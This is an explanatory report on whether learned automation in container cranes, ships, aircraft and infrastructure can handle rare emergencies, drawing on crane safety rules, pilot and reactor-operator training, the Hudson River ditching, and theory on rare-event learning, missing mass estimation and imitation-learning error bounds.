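# Can machines trained on data handle rare emergencies? Safety assurance for automation in transport, ports and critical infrastructure

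## What is a rare emergency, and which machines are asked to handle one?

Ports, railways, shipping lines and power grids have used automation for decades. Some of the newer automation uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to recorded data instead of writing every rule themselves. Those records come mostly from ordinary working days. A rare emergency is a dangerous situation so infrequent that operating records hold few or no examples of it. People who run cranes, ships and trains prepare for such situations, although most will never face one. Whether a machine trained mostly on ordinary days can take over that part of their work depends on what it would have to do, as a crane on a container quay illustrates.

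A quay crane (or ship-to-shore crane) runs on rails along the water's edge and reaches over the ship with a long boom. A trolley travels along the boom, carrying a suspended steel frame, called a spreader, that locks onto the corners of a container. In the US, eCFR's *Terminals handling intermodal containers or roll-on roll-off operations* requires employers to direct employees to stay clear of the area beneath a suspended container. Suppose a worker forgets this instruction and walks under one. The outcome then depends on the crane and whoever controls it. Lowering the container could crush the worker. Stopping leaves it overhead, probably swinging. Continuing may move it clear of the worker, or over a second worker whom nobody has noticed.

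A crane can also lose power in mid-lift, an emergency its brakes are designed to handle without machine learning. In normal work, the hoist motors raise and stop the load, and the brakes only hold it still. When the motors cannot stop the load, the same brakes have to, as WorldCargo News' *Safety improvements for container crane brakes* explains. It lists power loss as a typical emergency, along with overspeed, overload and a snagged load. US rules in OSHA's *Cranes and derricks* require at least one holding brake on every hoisting unit, acting directly on the motor shaft or gear train. *Recommended Minimum Safety Features for Quay Container Cranes* (2019), from the insurer TT Club and the industry bodies ICHCA International and PEMA, also recommends brakes on the rope drums themselves, which close at an emergency stop or when the speeds on the two sides of the gearbox stop matching.

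The brakes only deal with the first moments of an emergency, though. Step Change in Safety's *Uncontrolled lowering of load* (2013) describes a crane working with a supply vessel, not on a quay, whose hydraulic system tripped while it held a seven-tonne container. The brakes held until the crew restored the hydraulics, which released the brake by design in the mode the crane was in. The container came down out of control onto a hose and a guardrail. There was no emergency procedure for restoring the pressure safely.

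### Four tasks

To say that a machine "covers" an emergency can mean four different things:

1. Noticing that something is wrong.
2. Recognising which emergency procedure applies. An emergency procedure is a set of actions that an organisation lays down in advance for a recognised kind of emergency.
3. Carrying the procedure out.
4. Acting sensibly when no procedure fits.

In the 2013 incident, some of these tasks went better than others. The equipment detected the loss of pressure and the crane stopped, so the first task went well enough, although the common alarm did not identify the specific cause. The brakes also held the load. The crew then had to restart a crane with a load hanging from it, and they had no procedure for doing so. Step Change in Safety recommended writing one and adding suspended-load exercises, which would turn a case of the fourth task into a case of the second and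 third. Much safety engineering works this way, with new procedures written after someone meets a situation that no existing procedure fits.

A machine can do one task very well and another not at all. A camera system that finds every person on the quay has done the first task, but if it can only sound a buzzer, someone else must still do the other three.

### The basic terms

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a container hanging over a walkway. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In the simplest calculation, an analyst multiplies the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity and adds up the results. In an invented example, a terminal makes 200,000 lifts a year, a person steps under the load in one lift out of 10,000, and a detector misses one such person in 100. That means 20 people step under loads each year, and the detector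 misses about one every five years. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would miss about one every fifty years. The better detector lowers the probability of harm, but the hazard and the severity if the load falls stay the same.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work: place, weather, traffic and the state of the equipment. People tend to forget the state of the equipment. In March 2025 the ship *Gaschem Homer* lost propulsion in the Port of Brisbane. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of propulsion of Gaschem Homer, Port of Brisbane, Queensland* reports that the crew had forgotten to switch two of the three generators to automatic mode. The power management system could not share the load among them, so the bow thruster overloaded the one available generator and the ship blacked out. The investigators called the ship's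 procedures "generic and non-informative". Nothing in their account involves machine learning. The automation needed the generators to be in automatic mode, and nothing ensured that they were.

A safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptable until help arrives. For a crane, that often means stopped with the load lowered. Programming a crane to stop whenever in doubt is not enough in high wind, however, because wind can blow it along its rails, so it has to reach the storm pins and tie-downs that fasten it to the quay. TT Club, ICHCA International and PEMA therefore recommend that a crane must *not* shut down automatically in high wind, even if the alarm sounds continuously. For sudden gusts, they list rail brakes designed for winds of 35 metres per second. OSHA requires the employer to post high-wind instructions in the cab. Travel along the rails has to stop at the crane's warning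 speed. At the shutdown speed, the crew has to move the boom clear of the ship if that is safe and secure the crane with every available means. It is not obvious how to follow both the industry recommendation and OSHA's requirements if the wind rises while the crane is still far from its pins.

Distribution shift occurs when the share of each kind of situation a model meets in use differs from its share in the training data. This is not the same as leaving the operating domain. A power failure in mid-lift is inside a crane's operating domain, because the designers have to allow for it, but it may be missing from the training data. A shift can also occur without an emergency. For example, a new class of ship can cause one on a calm day when nothing is wrong.

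### Learned and programmed parts in one crane

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Programmed automation follows rules and control laws that engineers wrote in advance. Sway control on a crane is an example of programmed automation. A container hanging from its ropes swings roughly like a pendulum, with a period of T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the rope and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the rope were 25 metres long, for example, the period would be about ten seconds. Engineers can use the period to write a law that speeds up and slows down the trolley so that the swing cancels out. The law requires no data from past lifts, and it works even in conditions that have never been recorded, provided that its assumptions hold and the rope-length sensor is accurate.

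No such formula exists for picking a person out of a camera image. People crouch, carry things and wear rain gear. Engineers instead collect labelled images and fit a model to them. Unlike with the pendulum law, nobody can tell from the model itself where it will stop working.

Most real machines mix the two. The clearest current example is Waterside Automation, the engineering company ABB's quay crane system, which MarineLink's *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (2026) reported on 19 May. Many terminals have already automated their yards, but a driver still does most of the work over the ship, where the target moves with the water. ABB's system uses cameras, motion sensors and "data analytics and AI" to lift and position containers automatically, allowing for the ship's movement and the weather. Operators move to an office and supervise several cranes at once.

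ABB does not specify which of these functions are learned, and the announcement names no terminal that uses the system. Other material from the company makes it likely that some are learned and others are not. The functions listed in ABB's *STS crane automation* include sway and skew control, ship profile scanning, path control and automatic landing. Port Technology's *Improving the operational performance of STS cranes*, an earlier description of the product line, describes a laser scanner that measures the height of the stacks on deck and a controller that steers the load along a safe path between chosen positions. Engineers can write all of these functions as geometry and control laws. But ABB's *Enabling trade through the world's container terminals* describes object recognition and machine learning as "directly integrated into crane automation systems".

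A crane of this mixed kind would work roughly as follows. A camera takes an image, and a learned model uses it to estimate, for example, the position of a container's corners. A programmed controller works out a path as if the estimate were correct and drives the motors, within programmed limits on speed, weight and travel. If the estimate is wrong, the crane puts the container in the wrong place even when the controller works perfectly. Anyone arguing that such a crane is safe therefore needs to know where the learned part ends, which an outsider cannot currently tell.

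In the announcement, ABB says the system includes "exception handling", a term that in the company's products can mean something much milder than handling emergencies. At the Rio Grande container terminal, where ABB supplies software that reads container numbers from camera images, an exception is a record that a clerk has to correct. Dealing smoothly with misread numbers is useful, but it is not evidence of how a system would handle a power failure.

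### What "trained quickly" can mean

A model can be ready in much less time than the years a crane driver may spend on the job. People call this quick training, a phrase that covers two separate things.

Training can be short in calendar time. In *AI accelerates productivity and safety in the world of ports*, Thomas Kumm, who manages port technology at ABB, describes how the company repeatedly uploads data from a terminal, trains on it and sends back new algorithms. Traditionally, he writes, a crane kept the performance it had at delivery until somebody replaced its hardware and software after 10 to 15 years. Short training is not a fault in itself, because a computer gets through examples far faster than a person does, and frequent retraining can include data from a recent near miss.

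The other is relevant experience, which more hours of the same work do little to increase. One year of records from the invented terminal above holds 200,000 lifts, 20 cases of a person under the load, perhaps one power failure in mid-lift and very likely no fire. A model trained on all of these records has had plenty of practice at lifting containers but very likely none at dealing with fires. Similarly, a car may have millions of kilometres of driving data with hardly any burning vehicles in them.

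Kumm claims that ABB's data, which come from terminals around the world, cover "exceptional events" as well as different ships and scenarios. Pooling data from many terminals is a sensible way to collect more rare cases. But he gives no numbers and does not say what the events were, so it is unclear how many were emergencies.

### Where learned components work today

Most container terminals still have no automated operations. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 that have some, out of about 850. The list covers every kind of automation, most commonly the automated stacking yard. Kumm dates the first automated yard cranes to more than 30 years ago. Remote control is different from automation. A person outside the cab operates the rail cranes that the operator HHLA commissioned in Hamburg this August, according to Port Strategy's *HHLA advances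 remote rail crane operations* (2026).

In an emergency, the number of learned components matters less than their authority, meaning what happens in the physical world when the model gives an output. The software at Rio Grande has very little authority. It records container numbers, door direction, seals and hazardous-material labels, and clerks can correct the record. A misread hazard label could still matter a great deal to a fire crew.

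Systems that warn people are a step up. PortNews (2026), citing a company statement, reports that a terminal at Busan in South Korea put 28 AI cameras on 14 quay cranes into service on 16 September. The cameras locate workers on foot. If a worker is in the lane of a straddle carrier (a tall vehicle that carries a container between its legs), the driver gets a warning at 15, 10 and 5 metres but still has to brake. The reported accuracy for locating workers is better than 20 centimetres. That figure covers only workers the system has detected, so it doesn't show how often the system misses one. For people who secure containers on ships, TT Club, ICHCA International and PEMA recommend a cruder technology that stops dangerous crane movements at once instead of only warning, using a tag on the worker's helmet or shoe.

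The port of Qingdao in China has systems for both warning and planning. *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*, a report by the state media outlet People's Daily Online that relies on the port's own managers, describes an AI model that monitors the port's cameras for breaches of 208 programmed rules and sends alerts. This system, too, combines learned and programmed parts. The report also describes a system that has planned berths since November 2025 and sends instructions directly to port equipment. It puts that system's accuracy at "around 80 percent" but does not define accuracy. That figure may be good enough for scheduling, but nobody would accept it from a component that decides whether a load may be lowered.

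In power grids and railways, giving learned systems real authority is still mostly a research aim. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the plans of a European project whose contributors include the grid operators RTE and TenneT and the railways SBB and DB. The project aims to improve forecasts of demand and renewable supply, reschedule trains faster, and eventually develop autonomous systems that work under human supervision. For now, its models are trained in simulated networks. Driverless metros have long existed, but they rely mainly on programmed automation and on tracks closed to everyone else. On ships, learned vision serves mostly as an extra lookout for the officer on watch.

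Automation has gone furthest in road vehicles. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo carry passengers on public streets without a driver, and learned models do much of the perceiving of the road and predicting what others will do. Ports are also introducing driverless vehicles on their own enclosed sites. A third order brings the fleet of driverless trucks at Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, to 100, according to FleetPoint's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100*. The trucks use laser scanners and cameras to navigate among vehicles that people drive. A driver in one of those trucks would have noticed the smoke, followed the emergency drill, and improvised if the drill did not fit. Without a driver, the truck has to do all of that itself, or someone has to do it remotely.

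## How do people learn procedures they may never use?

A driver who smells smoke in the cab has probably never dealt with a burning truck before. People in many dangerous jobs are in the same position, practising for an emergency, perhaps in a simulator, and then going back to ordinary work for months or years. Airline pilots, nuclear reactor operators and ship's officers are a useful comparison because official rules set how often they must practise.

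### Hours and intervals

Under the standard US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and take either another check or a simulator course in between. An airline can run its own programme instead if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approves it. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes such a programme at US Airways. New pilots took a nine-day introductory course, then a 23-day course that included eight days of simulator training. After that, they returned each year for three days of classes and simulator sessions, and did distance learning every quarter. Another airline, whose simulator training the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) observed over 40 sessions, ran a two-day programme twice a year.

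Pilots spend the rest of their working time on ordinary flights. Chesley Sullenberger, the US Airways captain who landed flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009, had flown 155 hours in the previous 90 days, a rate of about 630 hours a year. Even if he had spent eight hours on emergencies during each of his three training days a year, which he did not, he would have flown about 26 hours for every hour of practice.

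Reactor operators practise much more. In the US, their licences last six years, and they have to pass an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. Many US plants rotate their crews so that each one spends about one week in five or six in training. This training matters because a reactor can run at steady full power for more than a year, which gives its operators little to do that resembles an emergency. To keep a licence active, an operator also has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter.

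The international maritime convention SOLAS requires every crew member to take part in a fire drill and an abandon-ship drill each month. Every five years, officers must also show that they can still fight fires and handle survival craft. An officer who stands two four-hour watches a day is on watch for about 240 hours a month. If we assume each drill takes an hour, the two drills add only two hours. The crane crew in the 2013 incident had no procedure to practise, because nobody had written one.

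### Procedures for people who don't know what is wrong

Practice helps only if people pick the right procedure. Until 1979, reactor operators mostly used event-based procedures. They had to work out what had happened, such as a break in a steam pipe, and then open the procedure for that event.

In the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a procedure for leaks did not help the operators because they did not know they had a leak. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the controls sent the valve the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut back the flow because another instrument indicated that there was too much water and they had been trained not to overfill the system. About half of the reactor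 core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to adopt symptom-based procedures, which start from what operators can read on their instruments. To keep the fuel safe, the crew repeatedly checks whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether there is enough water to cool the core, whether the heat can get out, and whether the containment building is intact. If one of these safety functions has failed, the procedure gives ways to restore it, whatever the cause. For example, a crew can add water to an overheating core before anyone knows where the water is going. Many plants have kept event-based procedures as well, because a crew that knows what broke can respond more precisely.

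Symptom-based procedures can cover combinations of failures that nobody thought of, as long as the failures affect one of the listed functions. But they need working instruments and, like any long checklist, they can take too long. When smoke appeared on Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the crew's checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to finish. The NTSB notes that the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire.

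### What the routine years add

Ordinary work teaches people how their equipment behaves. A crane driver learns how a heavy container moves in a gust and how long the trolley takes to stop. Drivers also get used to how the crane normally sounds and feels, which can help them notice a fault before any alarm goes off.

Pilots' accounts give some support for this. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 13 participants discussed what happens when a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position or motion. Eleven said training helped them recognise it. Formal courses came years apart, but real episodes typically came days to months apart, so the pilots had many more chances to learn from ordinary flying. These are the pilots' own impressions. Disorientation is also common enough for pilots to get this practice by accident, whereas few will ever get the same practice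 with a double engine failure.

People also bring knowledge from outside the job. In 2011, the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan cut the power to most of the instruments in the control room for Units 1 and 2. Workers collected car batteries and wired them to read some of the gauges. Knowing that cars have batteries is everyday knowledge, but the workers also needed knowledge of the plant to decide which gauges mattered most and where to connect the batteries.

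It is hard to say how much each kind of knowledge contributes. Routine work can also do harm. Someone who has heard a hundred false alarms may ignore the next one, and people who mostly supervise automation can lose skills.

### The same emergency, presented differently

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots apply practised responses in less familiar situations. For their 2013 paper, they put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. All 18 responded correctly to every one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in situations that differed from those usually used in training,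 the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the three events:

- an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift
- low-level wind shear, a sudden change of wind close to the ground
- an engine failure on take-off

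The pilots took longer to respond to the surprising versions and were less likely to carry out the procedures correctly.

The pilots probably knew the procedures, since they had handled the same emergencies without trouble in their familiar form. They seem to have had more difficulty with the second of the four tasks, recognising which procedure applied. Geven similarly concluded that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its different forms, and that ordinary drills give them little chance to do so. Casner recommended varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Later simulator experiments also suggest that less predictable training helps pilots deal with unexpected situations.

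Eighteen pilots of one aircraft type are a small sample, and the results do not show whether the pilots failed to understand the situation or were shaken by it. Researchers distinguish between the two. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used sudden, loud or immediately threatening events to startle pilots, and rare, unfamiliar or hard-to-explain events to surprise them. A machine won't be startled, but it can misread a situation that differs from its training data.

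Pilots have made the same kind of mistake with passengers on board. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but in 2009 the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls instead. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses*, this overrode an automatic safety system, and the aircraft crashed in Clarence Center, New York.

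### Flight 1549

Four weeks before the Colgan crash, another crew handled a surprise much better. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. About two minutes later, at 2,818 feet (860 metres), it hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Bird strikes rarely damage two engines. Between 1990 and 2008, according to the NTSB, birds damaged one engine on 3,239 turbine-powered civil aircraft and two engines on 108.

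Within about ten seconds, Sullenberger had switched on the engine ignition and begun starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. He took over the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, and asked for the checklist for losing thrust in both engines. The A320 usually displays the actions for a failure on a screen, but this failure was one of six exceptions for which the airline's pilots had to open a handbook. Skiles had only 37 hours on the A320, but he found the page at once. He credited his recent training, as he had qualified on the aircraft two weeks earlier.

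Airbus had designed the best checklist the pilots had for a failure above 20,000 feet. Aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude, so Airbus reasoned that a double failure was most likely there. It had not considered writing a checklist for low altitude. In 2005 it had also merged the instructions for ditching (landing on water) into this checklist, which saved pilots from switching between documents but made the checklist three pages long.

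| Checklist instruction | What happened on flight 1549 |
|---|---|
| Fly at 300 knots, so that the airflow can turn the engines for a restart | The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike |
| Switch the engines off, wait 30 seconds and switch them on again | Skiles tried one engine at a time, and neither recovered |
| After the first restart attempts, start the auxiliary power unit | Sullenberger had already started it |
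| If no restart is possible, fly at the best gliding speed | The crew never reached this part |
| Prepare the aircraft for ditching before it descends to 3,000 feet | The crew never reached this part, and the geese hit at about this height |

FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* explains that the pilots were too low to gain the missing speed by diving. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were damaged beyond recovery, because nothing in the cockpit showed him the extent of the damage.

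US Airways pilots practised a double engine failure at 25,000 feet in the simulator. The first restart method always failed and the second always worked, so the exercise ended with one engine running, usually at 8,000 to 10,000 feet, and no one had to land without engine power. The airline taught ditching in the classroom, using a checklist for an aircraft with at least one working engine. None of the A320 operators that the NTSB contacted trained pilots for a double engine failure at low altitude.

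While Skiles worked through the checklist, Sullenberger flew the aircraft, talked to air traffic control and looked for somewhere to land. He considered returning to LaGuardia, but if he turned back and fell short, he would have had no other option. He judged that Teterboro Airport in New Jersey was too far away. That left the river, which was long, wide and smooth enough. He used a moderate flap setting because, in his experience, more flap would add drag without lowering the stall speed much. The aircraft landed on the water about three and a half minutes after it hit the geese. Everyone survived, but five people were seriously injured.

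Starting the auxiliary power unit early was critical, and the crew would not have reached that step in time if they had followed the checklist in order. It kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which prevents a stall. The aircraft needed that protection because Sullenberger let the speed fall too low without realising it. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. The NTSB partly blamed stress and workload for this. The low-speed warning probably did not sound because warnings about the approaching ground took priority. The aircraft hit the water hard enough to damage the fuselage.

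Investigators later asked pilots to fly the same emergency in simulators, knowing what was coming. When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately after the bird strike, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. When one pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and decide what to do, the attempt failed. A machine that detected the failure at once might therefore have reached a runway. But trying would have been a poor choice, because nearly half of the immediate turns failed and a direct return to LaGuardia would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan.

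In another set of runs, pilots tried to touch down on the water as gently as Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft for ditching. Only 1 of 12 usable attempts succeeded, and it was flown by an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. Regulators had approved the ditching procedure without requiring anyone to show that ordinary pilots could carry it out. Sullenberger and Skiles had no checklist for a double engine failure at low altitude and had to improvise. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write one and that airlines train pilots for such a failure.

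### What should a machine have to beat?

A fair human baseline is the measured performance of trained people when an emergency surprises them. Comparing a machine with an imaginary pilot who never makes mistakes would be wrong, as would comparing it only with Sullenberger and Skiles, who made some mistakes themselves.

Scheduled checks overstate how well people handle emergencies. Casner's pilots did perfectly when the emergencies came in the expected form. Simulators also understate how long people take to respond. David Woods, who studies complex human-machine systems at Ohio State University, says in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in a real aircraft. In eight real take-offs that pilots abandoned, they took between 4.1 and 9.2 seconds to react, averaging 6.5. Eight cases is a small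 sample, but it is a better starting point for estimating reaction times than tests of people who are waiting for the alarm.

Accident reports, by contrast, make people look too bad, because they leave out the emergencies that crews dealt with before anything serious happened. Overall accident rates do include those flights. *Effects of unexpected event urgency* gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 40 per million in 1959. It credits pilot training with much of the improvement, but aircraft, engines and warning systems have also improved greatly. The rate therefore reflects crews and their equipment together, and most of the flights it covers had no emergency.

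It would be more useful to know how often crews succeed in each kind of emergency when they aren't expecting it. In an invented example, 85 of 100 crews land safely after an unannounced engine failure in a simulator, and an automated system lands safely in 95 of the same 100 cases. When there is smoke in the cabin, the crews manage 60 out of 100 cases and the system manages 5. If the two emergencies are equally common, the crews succeed 72.5% of the time overall and the system 50%. But if engine failures were nine times as common as smoke, the system would have the higher average, at 86% to 82.5%, and would still fail almost every time there was smoke.

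## Why is a rare event hard to learn from data?

Ordinary training could easily produce a system like the invented one above, which handles engine failures well but smoke very badly. Engineers usually fit a model by minimizing its average error on the training records, and an event that rarely appears in those records has little effect on the average.

### One example in a million

Suppose a terminal has records of a million lifts, and the crane lost power in exactly one of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Engineers want a model that reads the crane's sensors and labels each lift "normal" or "emergency". They train it like this:

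1. The model labels a batch of 1,000 lifts.
2. A program compares the labels with what really happened and calculates the average error.
3. The program works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the error falls, and changes them slightly.
4. It repeats these steps with the next batch.

Suppose a power failure occurs in one lift in a million, and a model is trained on batches of 1,000 lifts. Only one batch in a thousand contains the failure, and even in that batch, training averages the error on it with the errors on 999 ordinary lifts. A model that labels every lift "normal" is right 99.9999% of the time. A model that catches the power failure but raises two false alarms makes two mistakes instead of one, so its average error is higher, although any terminal operator would prefer it.

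Many training programs use a finer measure called log loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that then happens. Suppose there is one power failure in a million container lifts, and the model gives every lift a one-in-a-million chance of being an emergency. The power failure adds −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8, to the total loss, while all the other lifts together add about 1. The model can therefore lower its loss considerably by singling out the power failure, but it can do so by memorising an irrelevant detail of that lift, such as the container's exact weight. If the same model also has to locate containers, an improvement of 0.0001 per lift in that task would lower the total loss by 100, far more than the model could gain by predicting the emergency perfectly.

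One remedy is reweighting, for example by counting the power failure a million times. It then has as much influence as all the other lifts combined, but it is still one failure on one crane, with one load in one kind of weather. A handful of failures may also have too little variety. If all five recorded failures happened at night, the model may learn to treat darkness as a sign of power failure, and extra weight would strengthen that mistake. The records may also contain no failures. If power fails in one lift in a million on average, there is a 37% chance that a million lifts include none.

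*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with the usual remedies for class imbalance, in which one class of example vastly outnumbers another. Repeating the rare examples can make a model overfit, which means it matches those examples closely but does badly on new ones. Discarding common examples loses information, and giving rare examples more weight in training often causes many false alarms.

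False alarms are a serious problem when almost everything is normal. In another invented example, a detector catches 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary lifts. If one lift in 10,000 is an emergency, about 99% of the detector's alarms are false.

Bai and colleagues worked with data in which ordinary examples outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to 1. They first filtered out the obviously safe situations, then trained a classifier on the harder ones, and finally adjusted it using only sequences that ended in a critical event. They report fewer missed events and fewer false alarms than with older methods. But they tested their method on two simulated toy tasks, a moon lander and a two-legged walker, where researchers can get more failures by running the simulation longer, which a port can't do with real cranes.

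### The curse of rarity

Collecting more ordinary data helps less than one might expect. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that ordinary examples can drown out what a model could learn from the rare ones. Let X be the gradient for a single example, which represents the change to the model that this example calls for. Training averages X over n examples:

estimated gradient = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

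Rare critical events make up a share ρ of the examples. Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary examples call for changes that cancel out on average. In any limited set of examples, though, they do not cancel exactly, and what remains is noise. Replacing X with zero for every ordinary example would remove this noise without changing the average result. Liu and Feng compare the two methods by their variance, which measures how much the estimate jumps about from one set of examples to the next:

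variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance counting only rare examples

If ρ is one in a million, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times larger. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, n, so training would need at least a million times as many to get an equally steady signal.

The formula requires the gradients for ordinary examples to cancel and to be about as large as those for rare ones. (Strictly, the average of X² must be the same.) Liu and Feng defend the second condition mainly for the beginning of training, when the model's parameters are still random. But at that point a model usually has a lot to learn from ordinary examples, so their gradients don't cancel. Once the model handles ordinary examples well, their gradients do cancel, but they are probably much smaller than the gradients for rare events. The factor of a million is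 therefore only an illustration, which Liu and Feng did not test in an experiment. If the gradients differ in size, the proof shows only that including the ordinary examples never lowers the variance.

Training only on rare events is also difficult, because someone must choose which events to include. Liu and Feng argue that a model needs near misses, in which someone avoided the danger, as well as crashes. They would also leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger began. On the quay, the many incidents in which a worker steps under a load and walks away unharmed would therefore be valuable data, if someone recorded them.

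### How much has nobody seen yet?

Reweighting and filtering only help with kinds of event that are already in the records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often other kinds will turn up while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events recorded

If a hypothetical log of 10,000 abnormal events contains 300 kinds that occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at about 3% (300/10,000). *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains this formula as a form of cross-validation, which removes each event from the log in turn and checks whether any other event is of the same kind. The 300 events without a match would each have been new if they had come last.

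With 10,000 events, the estimate is fairly accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case average squared error of about 0.61/n, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. With only 15 events, and a terminal's log of real emergencies could easily be that short, the typical error could be about 20 percentage points. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. Three of the answers appeared only once, so the estimate was 20%, and the true value was 21%. With so few answers, such a close match was partly luck.

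The estimate is zero if every kind of event in the log has occurred at least twice, even though other kinds may be missing from the log. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the chance of a new kind reliably for every possible mix of events, so analysts have to make assumptions about the mix. They also have to decide what counts as a kind. If they list power failures in rain and power failures at night separately, more kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the next new event will be.

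Changing conditions are a bigger problem. The formula applies to independent events drawn from a mix that stays the same. A summer log contains no information about ice on the rails. A single storm might also add 20 similar events to the log, and these would not be independent.

Software testers face a related difficulty with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. *STADS* (2018) used the Good-Turing formula to put an upper limit on the chance that an error remains undiscovered. But many fuzzers use earlier results to choose later inputs, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) warn that if an engineer ignores this and stops when the estimated risk looks low enough, actually reducing the risk to that level could take orders of magnitude more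 testing.

Even in stable conditions, finding new kinds of event may be too expensive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises this possibility for hazards with a heavy tail, meaning a great many kinds that are each extremely rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of abnormal events come from 100,000 equally rare kinds. A log of 10,000 abnormal events would contain about 300 of these kinds, nearly all of them once. If engineers prepared the system for all 300, the chance that the next abnormal event is one of the other rare kinds would still be 2.991%. To halve the chance from 3% to 1.5%, they would need to log about 2.3 million abnormal events.

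### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A learned system can also get itself into unfamiliar situations. In imitation learning, engineers train a model to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Skilled crane drivers rarely let a load swing badly, so recordings of their work contain few examples of stopping a bad swing. If the model starts one through a small mistake, it has had little training in how to stop it and is more likely to make another mistake.

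Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can compound. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in situations that the expert visits, and T the number of steps. If each step can cost at most 1, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most:

T²ε

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10, and the worst possible total is 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the bound grows with the square of the number of steps by imagining a system that never recovers from its first mistake. In this example, the system would make a mistake in about 9.5% of runs, with about half of the steps remaining on average, so it would lose an average of 4.9 steps per run across all runs.

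The bound is much lower if an expert corrects the system in the situations it actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their method for doing this DAgger. Engineers let the learned system act, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The engineers then retrain the system on the old and new examples together, and repeat the process. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game and a version of Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. If the error rate is ε in the situations that the system itself reaches, the bound is:

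uTε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If u is 1, the bound for the same example is 0.1 instead of 10. But an expert can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a container. If one mistake ruins every remaining step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. No terminal would let a half-trained system move real containers to collect corrections, so engineers would probably have to collect many of them in simulation.

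Error grows with the square of T in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that error can grow linearly with T when a model learns by copying recordings, without any corrections. The proof requires that the model is trained with log loss, uses the same parameters at every step and can match the expert exactly. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation.

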